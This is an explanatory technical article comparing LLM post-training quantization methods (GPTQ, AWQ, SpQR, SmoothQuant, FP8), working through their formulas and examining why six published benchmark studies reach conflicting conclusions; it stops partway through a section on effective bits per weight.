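# Why published comparisons of LLM quantization methods disagree

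## How the five methods work and what each one leaves open

Quantization makes a trained neural network smaller by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Developers normally publish the weights in a 16-bit format, FP16 or BF16. The 175 billion weights of a model as large as GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 88 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Post-training quantization converts the finished model without retraining it.

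Studies often compare GPTQ, AWQ, SpQR, SmoothQuant and FP8, but they rank them differently, sometimes on the same models. Some of the disagreement arises because each name specifies only part of the conversion and leaves the rest to whoever runs it. Two laboratories can therefore both publish a score for "GPTQ" after building different models. FP8 is only a format for writing numbers in eight bits, so it also needs a conversion procedure.

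### Weights, activations and the W/A shorthand

Most of the computation in an LLM is matrix multiplication. A layer computes WX, where X is a list of input numbers called activations and W is a matrix of weights. Each row of W produces one output, and each column is multiplied by one input, called a channel. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations are new for every token (a word or a piece of a word).

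Researchers abbreviate precision with a W for weights and an A for activations, each followed by a number of bits. In Red Hat (2026), W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with the activations left at 16 bits. The shorthand does not distinguish integers from floating-point numbers, so Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) add a suffix in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, as in W8A8-INT, W8A8-FP and W4A16-INT.

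A GPU that writes text for one user, one token at a time, spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, as Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured on a desktop card in *AWQ*. Shrinking only the weights speeds up the fetching. Shrinking the activations too lets the chip do the multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic.

### Rounding with a shared scale

The simplest conversion is round-to-nearest (RTN). It takes a group of weights, works out one step size for the group (the scale, written Δ), divides every weight by the scale and rounds the result to an integer. The file then holds the small integers and one scale per group. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the scale and gets back an approximation of the original weight. In the symmetric version, which treats positive and negative numbers alike, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothQuant*, take the scale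 from the largest magnitude in the group:

q = round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

N is the number of bits. At four bits the denominator is 7, so the integers run from −7 to 7. For example, if one of eight weights is far larger than the others, with a magnitude of 1.40, the scale is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2.

| Original weight | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
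| Divided by 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.65 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 7.00 |
| Stored integer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Value at run time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Five of the seven small weights round to zero. The other two become 0.2 in magnitude instead of 0.11 and 0.13. The outlier, 1.40, is reproduced exactly. The squared errors add up to 0.0305. Without the outlier, the largest magnitude would be 0.13 and the scale about 0.0186. All seven remaining weights would then keep a nonzero integer, and their squared errors would add up to about 0.00007, roughly 400 times less. The outlier therefore causes nearly all the error in the other weights, and a good part of what GPTQ's successors add is meant to reduce that error.

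Even this small recipe has variants. Lin and colleagues print the formula with 2^(N−1) in the denominator, which makes the scale 0.175. On that scale the weight 0.09 no longer rounds to zero, and 1.40 lands on 8, one more than a signed 4-bit integer can hold, so the software has to clip it. Kurtić and colleagues give an asymmetric version, which stretches the grid from the smallest weight to the largest and stores the offset (the zero point) as well:

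q = round((w − min) / Δ), with Δ = (max − min) / (2^N − 1)

On the same eight numbers, this gives a scale of 1.53 / 15 = 0.102 and a total squared error of about 0.0063, roughly a fifth of the symmetric figure. The gain is that large because the example has one large positive weight and no negative weight of similar size. A group with outliers on both sides would gain little.

Another choice is how many weights share one scale. A whole matrix can share one (per-tensor), each output row can have its own (per-channel), or each run of, say, 128 neighbouring weights can have its own (groupwise, usually abbreviated g128 for that size). With smaller groups, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer other weights, but the file has to store more scales.

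### Errors in a layer and errors in a model

Squared error on the weights is easy to compute, but a user cares about what the whole model does. The usual quick measure of that is perplexity. A test program feeds the model a text, records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

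Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of 8.34 on WikiText-2, a standard test set, for the unquantized OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights.

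None of the five methods minimises perplexity. GPTQ, AWQ and SpQR work on one layer at a time and try to keep that layer's output close to the original, which does not obviously preserve the behaviour of the whole model. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded a trained and a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-32B to four bits. The weights were equally close to the originals in both copies, yet the error in the final internal state was 5.5 times larger in the random one. In the trained network, the error that each block of layers adds tends to cancel part of the error from earlier blocks. Layerwise objectives are therefore a proxy for preserving the model's behaviour, and they work partly because of this cancellation.

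### GPTQ: round a column, then correct the rest

GPTQ starts from the observation that rounding errors can cancel. Frantar and colleagues run a small set of texts, the calibration data, through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. They then look for the quantized matrix Ŵ that changes the layer's output least:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖² over all Ŵ whose entries lie on the grid

The method first sets the grid, meaning the scales and zero points. It then chooses a grid point for each weight, and the nearest one is often the wrong choice.

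The first two example weights, 0.11 and −0.07, show why. With the scale still at 0.2, suppose that the inputs they multiply are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.8 over the calibration data. RTN rounds the weights to 0.2 and 0, which are too high by 0.09 and 0.07. Because the inputs tend to rise together, the two errors add up in the output. GPTQ also rounds 0.11 to 0.2, but then lowers the second weight by 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 to compensate. This gives −0.142, which rounds to −0.2. The result is further from the original weight than RTN's (0.13 away instead of 0.07), but the average squared error in the output over the data falls from 0.023 to 0.006.

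For a full row of weights, the size of each correction comes from the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which records how strongly every pair of inputs moves together. H is the Hessian of the objective, its matrix of second derivatives, hence the phrase "second-order information". After rounding weight number j, GPTQ changes all the weights it has not yet rounded by

δ = −(w_j − quant(w_j)) / [H⁻¹]_jj × (column j of H⁻¹)

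This is the best possible correction for a single rounding error if the remaining weights can take any value. The procedure later rounds those weights to grid points too, so it is only approximate overall.

In practice the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It loads one Transformer block (a group of about six layers) into GPU memory, passes the calibration data through it and accumulates H for each layer. The original calibration set consists of 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages.
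2. It adds a small constant to the diagonal of H, 1% of the average diagonal value, to keep the inversion numerically stable. Without such damping, and a careful way of computing the inverse, large models almost always produce a few layers with wildly wrong corrections.
3. It rounds the first column of W in every row at once, computes the errors and corrects the columns to the right. Then it moves to the next column.
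4. It sends the data through the block once more, now with quantized weights, and uses the result as input for the next block. Later blocks thus calibrate on inputs that already contain the errors of earlier ones.

To run faster, GPTQ corrects only the columns in the current batch of 128 and updates the rest of the matrix when the batch is done. This 128 is unrelated to the 128 in g128, though the two numbers often appear together in configuration files.

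An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, picked the least harmful weight to round next, separately for each row. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order does nearly as well on large layers. When all rows share that order, the algorithm updates H⁻¹ once per column instead of once per weight. The order still has some effect because the last columns receive corrections for errors in all the earlier ones, and few or no columns remain to compensate for their own errors. A later option, which many configuration files list as "act order", therefore reorders the columns using the diagonal of the Hessian matrix.

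The GPTQ paper deliberately leaves the choice of quantization grid open, describing the method as compatible with practically any grid. Its main experiments used one asymmetric min–max scale per row, with smaller groups as an option. Kurtić and colleagues also use GPTQ, but with groups of 128 and each scale chosen to minimise squared error, which can mean clipping the largest weight to give the others a finer grid. The original method does not quantize activations, so a GPTQ model is W4A16 or W3A16 unless someone adds activation quantization separately.

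### AWQ: change the units before rounding

Lin and colleagues, who developed activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ), found that 1% or less of the weight channels matter far more than the rest, and that these channels can be identified by the size of their activations but not by the size of their weights. Keeping these channels in 16 bits would protect them, but mixing two precisions in one matrix is awkward for hardware. AWQ gets a similar effect by multiplying the important channels by a factor s > 1 before rounding and dividing the matching activations by s, which leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding.

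Suppose the sixth example weight, 0.09, is usually multiplied by an activation of 10, so it should contribute 0.9. RTN rounds the weight to 0, and the contribution is lost. Multiplying the weight by s = 2 gives 0.18, which rounds to 0.2, and dividing the activation by 2 gives 5. The contribution is now 1.0, so the error falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The largest weight in the group is still 1.40, so the scale is still 0.2 and the other seven weights round to the same values as before.

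That last condition can fail. If the important channel were the one that holds the 1.40, doubling it would push the scale to 0.4, and all seven small weights would round to zero. Lin and colleagues counted how often something of this kind happens. When they scaled the most important 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B, the group's scale changed in 2.8% of cases at s = 1.25, in 8.2% at s = 2 and in 21.2% at s = 4. Protecting one channel harder costs the others more, so AWQ searches for a compromise. It minimises

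‖Q(W·diag(s)) · diag(s)⁻¹X − WX‖

where Q is plain round-to-nearest and s holds one factor per input channel. Searching over thousands of separate factors would be unstable, because rounding has no useful gradient. AWQ ties them all to a single number instead:

s = (average activation magnitude of the channel)^α, with α between 0 and 1

The program multiplies each channel by its average activation magnitude raised to the power α, so α = 0 changes nothing, and a channel with an average magnitude of 16 gets a factor of 4 at α = 0.5. It tries 20 values of α for the layer, keeps the one with the smallest error, and then clips the largest weights where that reduces the squared error further.

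GPTQ and AWQ aim to minimize nearly the same quantity, the change in a layer's output on calibration data. GPTQ adjusts individual weights to compensate for one another's rounding errors, while AWQ rescales each channel and then rounds every weight to its nearest grid point. AWQ fits only one number per layer, whereas GPTQ fits one per weight, and Lin and colleagues argue that this makes AWQ less prone to overfitting the calibration texts.

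The person running AWQ still has to choose the group size (128 in the paper), the calibration texts (a small sample of the Pile, a public text collection), how finely to search and whether to clip. Like GPTQ, AWQ leaves the activations in 16 bits. It divides some of them by s, but the software can usually merge that division into the preceding layer, so it adds no computation at run time.

### SpQR: take the outliers out

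The most direct way to handle the 1.40 in the example is to remove it from the group and store it separately. SpQR (Sparse-Quantized Representation; Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) does this with about 1% of the weights, keeping them in 16 bits and quantizing the rest to three or four bits. In the example, this reduces the scale of the remaining seven weights from 0.2 to 0.0186.

The size of a weight does not decide whether it counts as an outlier. SpQR asks how much damage rounding that weight would do to the layer's output if every other weight were free to compensate. Up to a constant, this sensitivity has a closed form:

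sensitivity = (w − quant(w))² / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj

The numerator is the ordinary rounding error. The denominator is large when other inputs can stand in for input j, in which case an error there does little harm. GPTQ already computes this quantity, so SpQR needs no extra computation to get it. Dettmers and colleagues found that in some cases 1% of the weights accounted for more than 75% of the total error.

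SpQR processes each matrix from left to right, one narrow group of columns at a time. It computes the group's error, then recomputes it with each weight left out in turn. A weight whose removal lowers the error by more than a threshold τ becomes an outlier. SpQR then computes the scale and zero point from the remaining weights, and GPTQ rounds those weights and passes corrections to the columns on the right. Outliers can receive corrections too, so an outlier's stored 16-bit value generally differs from the original weight.

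SpQR also uses much smaller groups than the other methods, typically 8 to 32 weights. Sensitive weights often occur in short runs, for example within one attention head, and a small group keeps such a run from sharing a scale with unrelated neighbours. But a 16-bit scale for every 16 weights would add one bit per weight. SpQR therefore also quantizes the scales and zero points, usually to three bits, in second-level groups.

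SpQR has more settings for the user to choose than any of the other methods: the bits per weight, per scale and per zero point, two group sizes, and either the threshold τ or the share of outliers it should produce. To compress LLaMA-30B with almost no loss, Dettmers and colleagues used 4-bit weights, 3-bit scales and zero points, groups of 16 at both levels and τ = 0.1. The number of outliers depends on the other settings as well as τ, so they adjusted τ by binary search until they got the share they wanted. "SpQR at 4 bits" can mean either 4-bit base weights with outliers added or an average of four bits with everything included, and the two produce different models.

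### SmoothQuant: move the difficulty from activations to weights

SmoothQuant is designed for W8A8, which quantizes both weights and activations to 8-bit integers. Activations have worse outliers than weights, and Xiao and colleagues found some about 100 times as large as most other activation values. If a whole activation matrix shares one scale, a channel whose largest value is 100 times smaller than the matrix's largest can use only two or three of the 256 integer levels (256 / 100).

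These outliers do sit in the same few channels for every token. One scale per channel would therefore solve the problem, but the fast integer routines on a GPU can't use it: they multiply and add across the channels, so any rescaling has to happen outside that sum, per token or per output. SmoothQuant rescales the channels beforehand. It divides each activation channel j by a factor s_j and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the layer's output unchanged before rounding:

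s_j = (max|X_j|)^α / (max|W_j|)^(1−α)

If two channels have weights that both peak at 1 and activations that peak at 100 and 1, then α = 0.5 gives scaling factors of 10 and 1. The activation peaks become 10 and 1, so the second channel now has about 26 levels instead of fewer than three. The weight peaks also become 10 and 1. Half of the gap between the channels, on a logarithmic scale, has moved to the weights, which Xiao and colleagues found easier to quantize. Their default α is 0.5, but they used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more extreme activations.

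SmoothQuant uses the same algebra as AWQ, and several researchers worked on both methods. Both scale up weights, but AWQ does so to round the weights better, regardless of the effect on the activations. SmoothQuant does so to make the activations easier to round, although this makes the weights harder to round. Both papers write α for the exponent, but the two are not interchangeable. AWQ applies its exponent to average activation magnitudes, while SmoothQuant uses maxima and includes the weights in the formula.

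SmoothQuant computes its smoothing factor with a formula that evens out the peaks in activations and weights. It has no error function like GPTQ's, and its only search is a quick trial of several values of α on a sample of held-out text. After smoothing, it uses ordinary round-to-nearest.

Activation scales can be static, set once from calibration data before deployment, or dynamic, computed from the activations while the model runs, which is somewhat slower but adapts to the input. Xiao and colleagues define three levels, all with one scale per weight matrix. O1 uses dynamic scales per token, O2 uses one dynamic scale per activation matrix, and O3, the fastest, uses one static scale per activation matrix. They calibrated the smoothing factors and static scales on 512 sentences from the Pile. A comparison that reports "SmoothQuant" without the level omits a setting that can change the model's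 accuracy.

### FP8: a number format

FP8 is a floating-point format, a miniature version of FP16. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, proposed two layouts: E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2, with a wider range and coarser steps, for the gradients that training needs. Each name counts the exponent bits and the mantissa bits. An E4M3 number has one sign bit S, four exponent bits E and three mantissa bits M, and its value is

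(−1)^S × 2^(E−7) × (1 + M/8)

When E is 0, the formula becomes (−1)^S × 2^(−6) × M/8, which fills in the gap around zero. The extreme patterns are these:

| E4M3 bits (S.E.M) | Value |
|---|---|
| 0.0000.001 | 2⁻⁹, the smallest positive number |
| 0.0001.000 | 2⁻⁶, the smallest number under the main formula |
| 0.1111.110 | 1.75 × 2⁸ = 448, the largest number |
| 0.1111.111 | NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result) |

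The weight 0.11 equals 1.76 × 2⁻⁴. The nearest mantissa is 1.75, or M = 6, and the exponent field is −4 + 7 = 3, so the stored code is 0.0011.110, which decodes to 0.109375. The outlier 1.40 becomes 1.375. The steps between values are small near zero and grow to 32 at the top of the range, whereas INT8 spaces its levels evenly. Unlike most floating-point formats, E4M3 has no code for infinity. Its designers used those bit patterns for seven more magnitudes, from 256 to 448, which raised the largest number from 240 to 448.

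The format does not specify how to convert a model to it, and the industry standard, *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues, 2023), explicitly leaves the choice of scaling factors out of scope. Some scaling is still normal. For instance, multiplying the eight example weights by 320 moves the 1.40 to exactly 448, the top of the range. In 2022 Micikevicius, Stosic and their co-authors used a similar approach, with one factor per weight channel and one per activation matrix, and picked the best of three calibration rules for the activations. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) found that scaling by the maximum was sufficient for E4M3 and that more elaborate rules were no better. It also found that E5M2, which has a wider range, needed no range calibration.

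Current practice is simpler still. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving LLMs, documents a recipe in *FP8 W8A8* that needs no calibration data. It rounds the weights to nearest with one static scale per channel and scales the activations dynamically per token. The final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, stays in 16 bits. The same page also describes converting the model at load time, with one scale per weight matrix and one per activation matrix. The result of either method is called an FP8 model, although the two scale the weights and activations differently.

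During conversion, a value above 448 can become either 448 or NaN, and the standard calls for both modes to be available. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of test values for such formats, gives the example of 1,000, which becomes 448 under the convention in some AMD and Tenstorrent software and NaN in a library for Google's JAX. Chips also differ, with NVIDIA, Intel and Arm implementing the layout in the table and Graphcore using a variant without a negative zero, according to ONNX's *Float stored in 8 bits*. With sensible scaling, overflow should be rare in weights, so these differences probably matter most for activations under static scales.

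### Formats, algorithms and their combinations

The five methods belong to different categories. FP8 is a format, while SpQR combines a format with an algorithm for encoding weights in it. GPTQ and AWQ are algorithms for choosing low-bit weights, and SmoothQuant is a preparation step before 8-bit rounding. Deployment guides tend to separate these categories. For example, vLLM's *Compression Schemes* lists W4A16, W8A8-INT8 and W8A8-FP8 as formats, then names the algorithms that can produce each, such as GPTQ or AWQ for W4A16 and GPTQ for the integer weights of W8A8-INT8. Comparison tables often put all the names in one column, as though they were all alternatives to one another.

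Many of these methods can be combined. SpQR already includes GPTQ, and Lin and colleagues applied AWQ's scaling before GPTQ for 2-bit weights. The recipe in vLLM's *INT8 W8A8* applies SmoothQuant with a strength of 0.8 and then uses GPTQ to round the smoothed model's weights, with 512 chat transcripts for calibration. Kurtić and colleagues did much the same for their 70-billion-weight W8A8-INT model, so its score reflects GPTQ as much as SmoothQuant. An example from Red Hat (2025) is hard to place in any ranking of methods by name, because it quantizes the attention layers with GPTQ at W8A8 and the feed-forward layers with AWQ at W4A16.

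The table lists what each method's name specifies and what it leaves to the user. It includes RTN because AWQ, SmoothQuant and most FP8 recipes end with it.

| Name | What it quantizes | What it minimises | Calibration data | Settings the user must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | Weights, activations or both | The rounding error of each number on its own | None for weights; needed for static activation scales | Bits, symmetric or asymmetric grid, group size, clipping |
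| GPTQ | Weights | ‖WX − ŴX‖², layer by layer | Yes | Those of RTN, plus damping, column order, calibration texts |
| AWQ | Weights | Change in a layer's output, over one exponent α | Yes, a small set | Those of RTN, plus search grid, calibration texts |
| SpQR | Weights, except about 1% that stay in 16 bits | The GPTQ objective, after removing sensitive weights | Yes | Bits for weights, scales and zero points; two group sizes; outlier threshold; damping; column order; calibration texts |
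| SmoothQuant | Weights and activations, to INT8 | No explicit error; a formula evens out the channel peaks | Yes | α, static or dynamic activation scales, granularity of scales, weight-rounding algorithm, calibration texts |
| FP8 (E4M3) | Weights, usually activations too | Nothing; it is a format | Only for static activation scales | Scaling rule and granularity, static or dynamic scales, overflow handling, layers to leave in 16 bits |

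## What the published comparisons conclude

Six studies published between 2023 and 2026 compare the five methods or close relatives of them. At least four come from teams that include an inventor of one of the competing methods. Their results may still be right, but people usually know the best settings for their own method better than those for a rival's.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at MIT, introduced AWQ and tested it against GPTQ and RTN. Three of them (Ji Lin, Guangxuan Xiao and Song Han) had also created SmoothQuant. In the same year Dettmers and colleagues tested SpQR against the same two rivals. Their team included all four GPTQ authors, so some of its members had developed both SpQR, which won, and GPTQ, which lost. Neither team tested the other's method. *SmoothQuant+* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended SmoothQuant's channel scaling to 4-bit weights and compared the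 result with AWQ and RTN. That team works at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and had no part in the original SmoothQuant.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantized Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, invented none of the methods they tested. They work at two South Korean research institutes, ETRI and KETI, and at the company Neubla. The revised version, *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, published at the AI conference IJCAI in 2025, covers more models. Between the two versions, Kurtić and colleagues at Red Hat and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria disputed several of the conclusions. One of them, Dan Alistarh, also co-wrote the GPTQ and SpQR papers.

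The most recent of the six is *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues at Huawei. Their test models include Huawei's own openPangu. In a microscaling format (MXFP), every block of 32 numbers shares one scale, which must be a power of two.

In the table, "7B" means seven billion weights. V1 and V2 are the two editions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face. Each averages scores on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and V2's tests are harder.

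| Study | Models | Formats | Main metric | Winner, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA and Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 3- and 4-bit weights | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | AWQ, ahead of GPTQ and RTN |
| Dettmers and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA, 7B to 65B; Falcon, 7B and 40B | Weights at an average of 3.9 to 4.7 bits | Perplexity on three texts | SpQR, ahead of GPTQ and RTN |
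| Pan and colleagues, 2023 | Code Llama, 7B to 34B | 4-bit weights | HumanEval, 164 programming problems | SmoothQuant+, ahead of AWQ and RTN |
| Lee and colleagues, first version, 2024 | Vicuna, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, 2B to 405B | W4A16, W8A16, W8A8 | V1 and V2 averages | Weight-only methods at 405B; AWQ ahead of GPTQ; FP8 more stable than SmoothQuant |
| Kurtić and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3.1, 8B to 405B | W4A16-INT, W8A8-INT, W8A8-FP | V1 and V2 averages, chat, coding | FP8 nearly lossless; INT8 loses 1 to 3%; GPTQ level with AWQ on the leaderboards and ahead on open-ended tasks |
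| Lee and colleagues, final version, 2025 | The above plus Llama-3.2 and Llama-3.3, 1B to 405B | W4A16, W8A16, W8A8 | V1 and V2 averages | FP8 most robust; AWQ ahead of GPTQ; SmoothQuant fails at 405B |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, openPangu 7B, two vision-language models | MXFP at W8A8, W4A8 and W4A4 | Accuracy on five multiple-choice tests | GPTQ and its variants ahead of AWQ and SmoothQuant; a newer method, FlatQuant, most robust at W4A4 |

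### Opposite winners

The clearest disagreement is over GPTQ and AWQ. Lin and colleagues tested 4-bit versions of Code Llama 7B on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The AWQ version solved 40.6% of them at the first attempt, the RTN version 37.5% and the GPTQ version 32.0%. On the same test, Kurtić and colleagues found GPTQ ahead of AWQ, by 65.8 to 62.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 81.9 to 80.8 on the 70B model. Both results can be right because the models differ, but someone choosing a method for a coding assistant would get opposite advice. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the difference to how they clip weights, better calibration texts and a wider choice of tests.

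AWQ does not always beat plain rounding (RTN). It had lower perplexity than RTN on every model in Lin and colleagues' main table, but Pan and colleagues found RTN slightly ahead on HumanEval at 7B (36.6% to 36.0%) and 13B (33.5% to 31.7%), and AWQ well ahead only at 34B. Their own method tied with AWQ at 7B, one problem behind RTN, and won at 13B and 34B. At 34B it also scored higher than the unquantized model, 53.1% to 51.2%. However, they had calibrated it on the HumanEval problem descriptions, so the test favored their method.

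Whether GPTQ beats plain rounding (RTN) can depend on one setting, column reordering. On LLaMA-7B at 4 bits, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity (lower is better) of 5.96 for RTN, 6.22 for GPTQ without reordering, and 5.83 for GPTQ with it.

### Ties read as wins

Some comparisons draw stronger conclusions than their tables support. Lee and colleagues write in the final version of their paper that "AWQ consistently outperforms GPTQ across diverse tasks and model families". Their main tables cover nine Llama models on two leaderboards, which gives 18 averages to compare. Where two GPTQ scores appear below, the first is for the model quantized with AutoGPTQ and the second is for the same model quantized with llmcompressor.

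| Model | V1, GPTQ | V1, AWQ | V2, GPTQ | V2, AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.30 | 51.84 | 8.69 | 11.01 |
| Llama-2-13B | 56.82 | 57.77 | 13.42 | 14.09 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.03 | 65.66 | 17.80 | 18.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.97 / 66.91 | 67.42 | 21.02 / 20.83 | 20.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.51 / 78.54 | 78.70 | 39.95 / 38.77 | 40.39 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.76 | 82.20 | 45.91 | 42.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.67 | 42.09 | 6.55 | 8.78 |
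| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.64 | 59.76 | 18.19 | 19.23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.63 | 78.50 | 40.88 | 42.14 |

AWQ leads in 14 of the 18 and GPTQ in two (Llama-3.3-70B on V1 and Llama-3.1-405B on V2). In the other two, both for Llama-3.1-8B, the leader depends on which program made the GPTQ model. AWQ's lead is less than one point on a 100-point scale in eight of its 14 wins, and less than half a point in four of those.

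GPTQ's larger win, at 405B, comes entirely from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum word count. The GPTQ model scored 72.9 on that test and the AWQ model 47.5. AWQ leads 41.7 to 40.5 on the average of the other five V2 tests. Overall, AWQ came out ahead more often on Llama models, and by a wide margin on the smallest one.

The phrase "model families" is harder to defend. The main tables in the first version of the study also include V1 and V2 averages for Vicuna-7B and two Gemma models, and GPTQ leads in four of those six averages. The final version has these models in an appendix instead.

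The two versions also differ in their main findings. The 2024 abstract said that weight-only methods often did better in larger models, and it did not single out FP8 or AWQ. The final abstract ranks FP8 as the most robust and says that AWQ tends to beat GPTQ. The final version's conclusion still says that weight-only quantization performs better at 405B, though the first version's tables gave that finding little support. In those tables, weight-only quantization beat SmoothQuant at 405B but not FP8, which scored 78.43 on V1 and 56.41 on V2, compared with 78.10 and 56.39 for 4-bit GPTQ.

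Even the scoring method can change a close result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first version has AWQ just ahead of AutoGPTQ on V2, 35.56 to 35.53. For the final version, the team rescaled the scores to remove what random guessing would earn, as the leaderboard does, which put AutoGPTQ ahead, 21.02 to 20.92.

The case for FP8 over SmoothQuant rests almost entirely on one model, the 405B. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on five models, which gives ten averages to compare. FP8 leads in five, SmoothQuant leads in four, and they tie to two decimal places in one. Excluding the 405B model, the largest gap in either direction is 0.36 points.

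Kurtić and colleagues set out to correct the claim that AWQ beats GPTQ, but like Lee and colleagues, they found AWQ ahead on the leaderboards. AWQ leads in three of their four V1 and V2 averages. Taking the two leaderboards together, it is ahead by 0.23 points at 8B and 0.35 at 70B. Kurtić and colleagues reasonably call these scores near-identical, while Lee and colleagues counted gaps of that size as wins for AWQ.

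GPTQ's lead over AWQ in Kurtić and colleagues' results is on open-ended tasks, where it averages 2.9 points at 8B and 0.8 at 70B. GPTQ won all six comparisons, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but the 70B margins are thin. On Arena-Hard, where another LLM judges answers to 500 prompts, its lead at 70B was 0.3 points, while the 95% confidence intervals reached two to three points either way. One table mistakenly gives the 4-bit GPTQ model 56.3 on this test, which would put it behind AWQ's 56.7. The other tables give 57.0, which the scores of the two separate runs support.

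Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPTQ and a variant called MR-GPTQ "consistently outperform" AWQ and SmoothQuant, with one exception at W4A4. Their W8A8 results include further exceptions: GPTQ trails SmoothQuant on both language models, by 73.48 to 73.87 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 60.45 to 60.61 on openPangu. On openPangu it also trails AWQ and plain rounding (RTN), though MR-GPTQ beats all of them. At W4A8 on Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ leads clearly on accuracy, with 73.52 against 72.90 for AWQ, but its perplexity is worse than AWQ's and RTN's.

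The perplexity results in the AWQ paper have the same problem at 4 bits. Lin and colleagues list 14 combinations of model and bit width, and AWQ is best in all of them. At 3 bits it beats the better GPTQ version by 0.09 to 0.22. At 4 bits, the width most people use, the margin is only 0.01 to 0.05, and for four of the seven models it is 0.01, the smallest difference the printed results can show.

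The evidence that SpQR beats GPTQ is stronger. With slightly less than four bits per weight, SpQR had the lower perplexity in 17 of 18 combinations of model and text. In the exception, SpQR scored 19.114 on Falcon-7B and GPTQ scored 10.33, but the 19.114 is probably a misprint, since all the neighbouring values are close to 10. On LLaMA-7B, GPTQ raised the perplexity on WikiText-2 by 0.45 and SpQR raised it by 0.19.

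### Different sizes of loss

Two studies can also rank the methods in the same order but disagree about how much accuracy each one loses. The largest such disagreement concerns 8-bit integers on Llama-3.1-405B. On V2, Lee and colleagues found SmoothQuant 10.9 points behind FP8, while Kurtić and colleagues, using their own INT8 recipe, found a gap of 0.7 points. Both studies put FP8 first, but a company whose older GPUs lack FP8 support would rule out 8-bit integers after reading the first study and use them after reading the second.

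If anything, the INT8 losses in Kurtić and colleagues' averages are smaller than the summary figure of 1 to 3%. Across three model sizes and two leaderboards, their INT8 models scored between 97.3% and 101.5% of the baseline, and they scored higher than FP8 in three of the six averages.

The loss from a given number of bits varies just as much. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compared formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, on Llama-3.1-8B. The three formats labelled 3-bit lost from 0.7 to 4.0 points on the average of five tests. The comparison included none of the five methods, so its results cannot rank them.

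The early SpQR and AWQ papers both test 4-bit GPTQ with column reordering on LLaMA-7B, and both start from an unquantized perplexity of 5.68 on WikiText-2. In the SpQR paper, Dettmers and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.13 after quantization, a rise of 7.9%. In the AWQ paper, Lin and colleagues report 5.83, a rise of 2.6%. SpQR therefore outperformed a considerably weaker GPTQ baseline than AWQ did.

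None of the six studies compares AWQ with SpQR directly. But the two original papers report the same WikiText-2 baselines for all four LLaMA models, so their results can at least be compared indirectly.

| Model | Unquantized | SpQR, 4.6 to 4.7 bits | AWQ, "4-bit" | SpQR, 3.9 to 4.0 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 5.87 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 5.13 | 5.19 | 5.22 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.10 | 4.14 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
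| LLaMA-65B | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.62 | 3.68 |

AWQ falls between the two versions of SpQR on every model, so either method can win depending on which version of SpQR the comparison includes.

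## Equal bit widths that are not equal in size

A label such as "4-bit" gives the length of each stored integer but leaves out the scales, zero points and outliers needed to turn those integers back into weights. In the published comparisons, models labeled "4-bit" take between 4.0 and 4.7 bits per weight, and the extra fraction of a bit can improve accuracy more than a change of method does.

A fairer unit is effective bits per weight, the total storage divided by the number of weights. *CoS-VQ* (2026), which proposes a different way of encoding weights, gives the general rule that every stored component counts toward the total, including any lookup tables.

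### What the scales cost

Suppose that each weight takes n bits and that every G neighbouring weights share a 16-bit scale and a zero point of z bits. Then

effective bits per weight = n + (16 + z) / G
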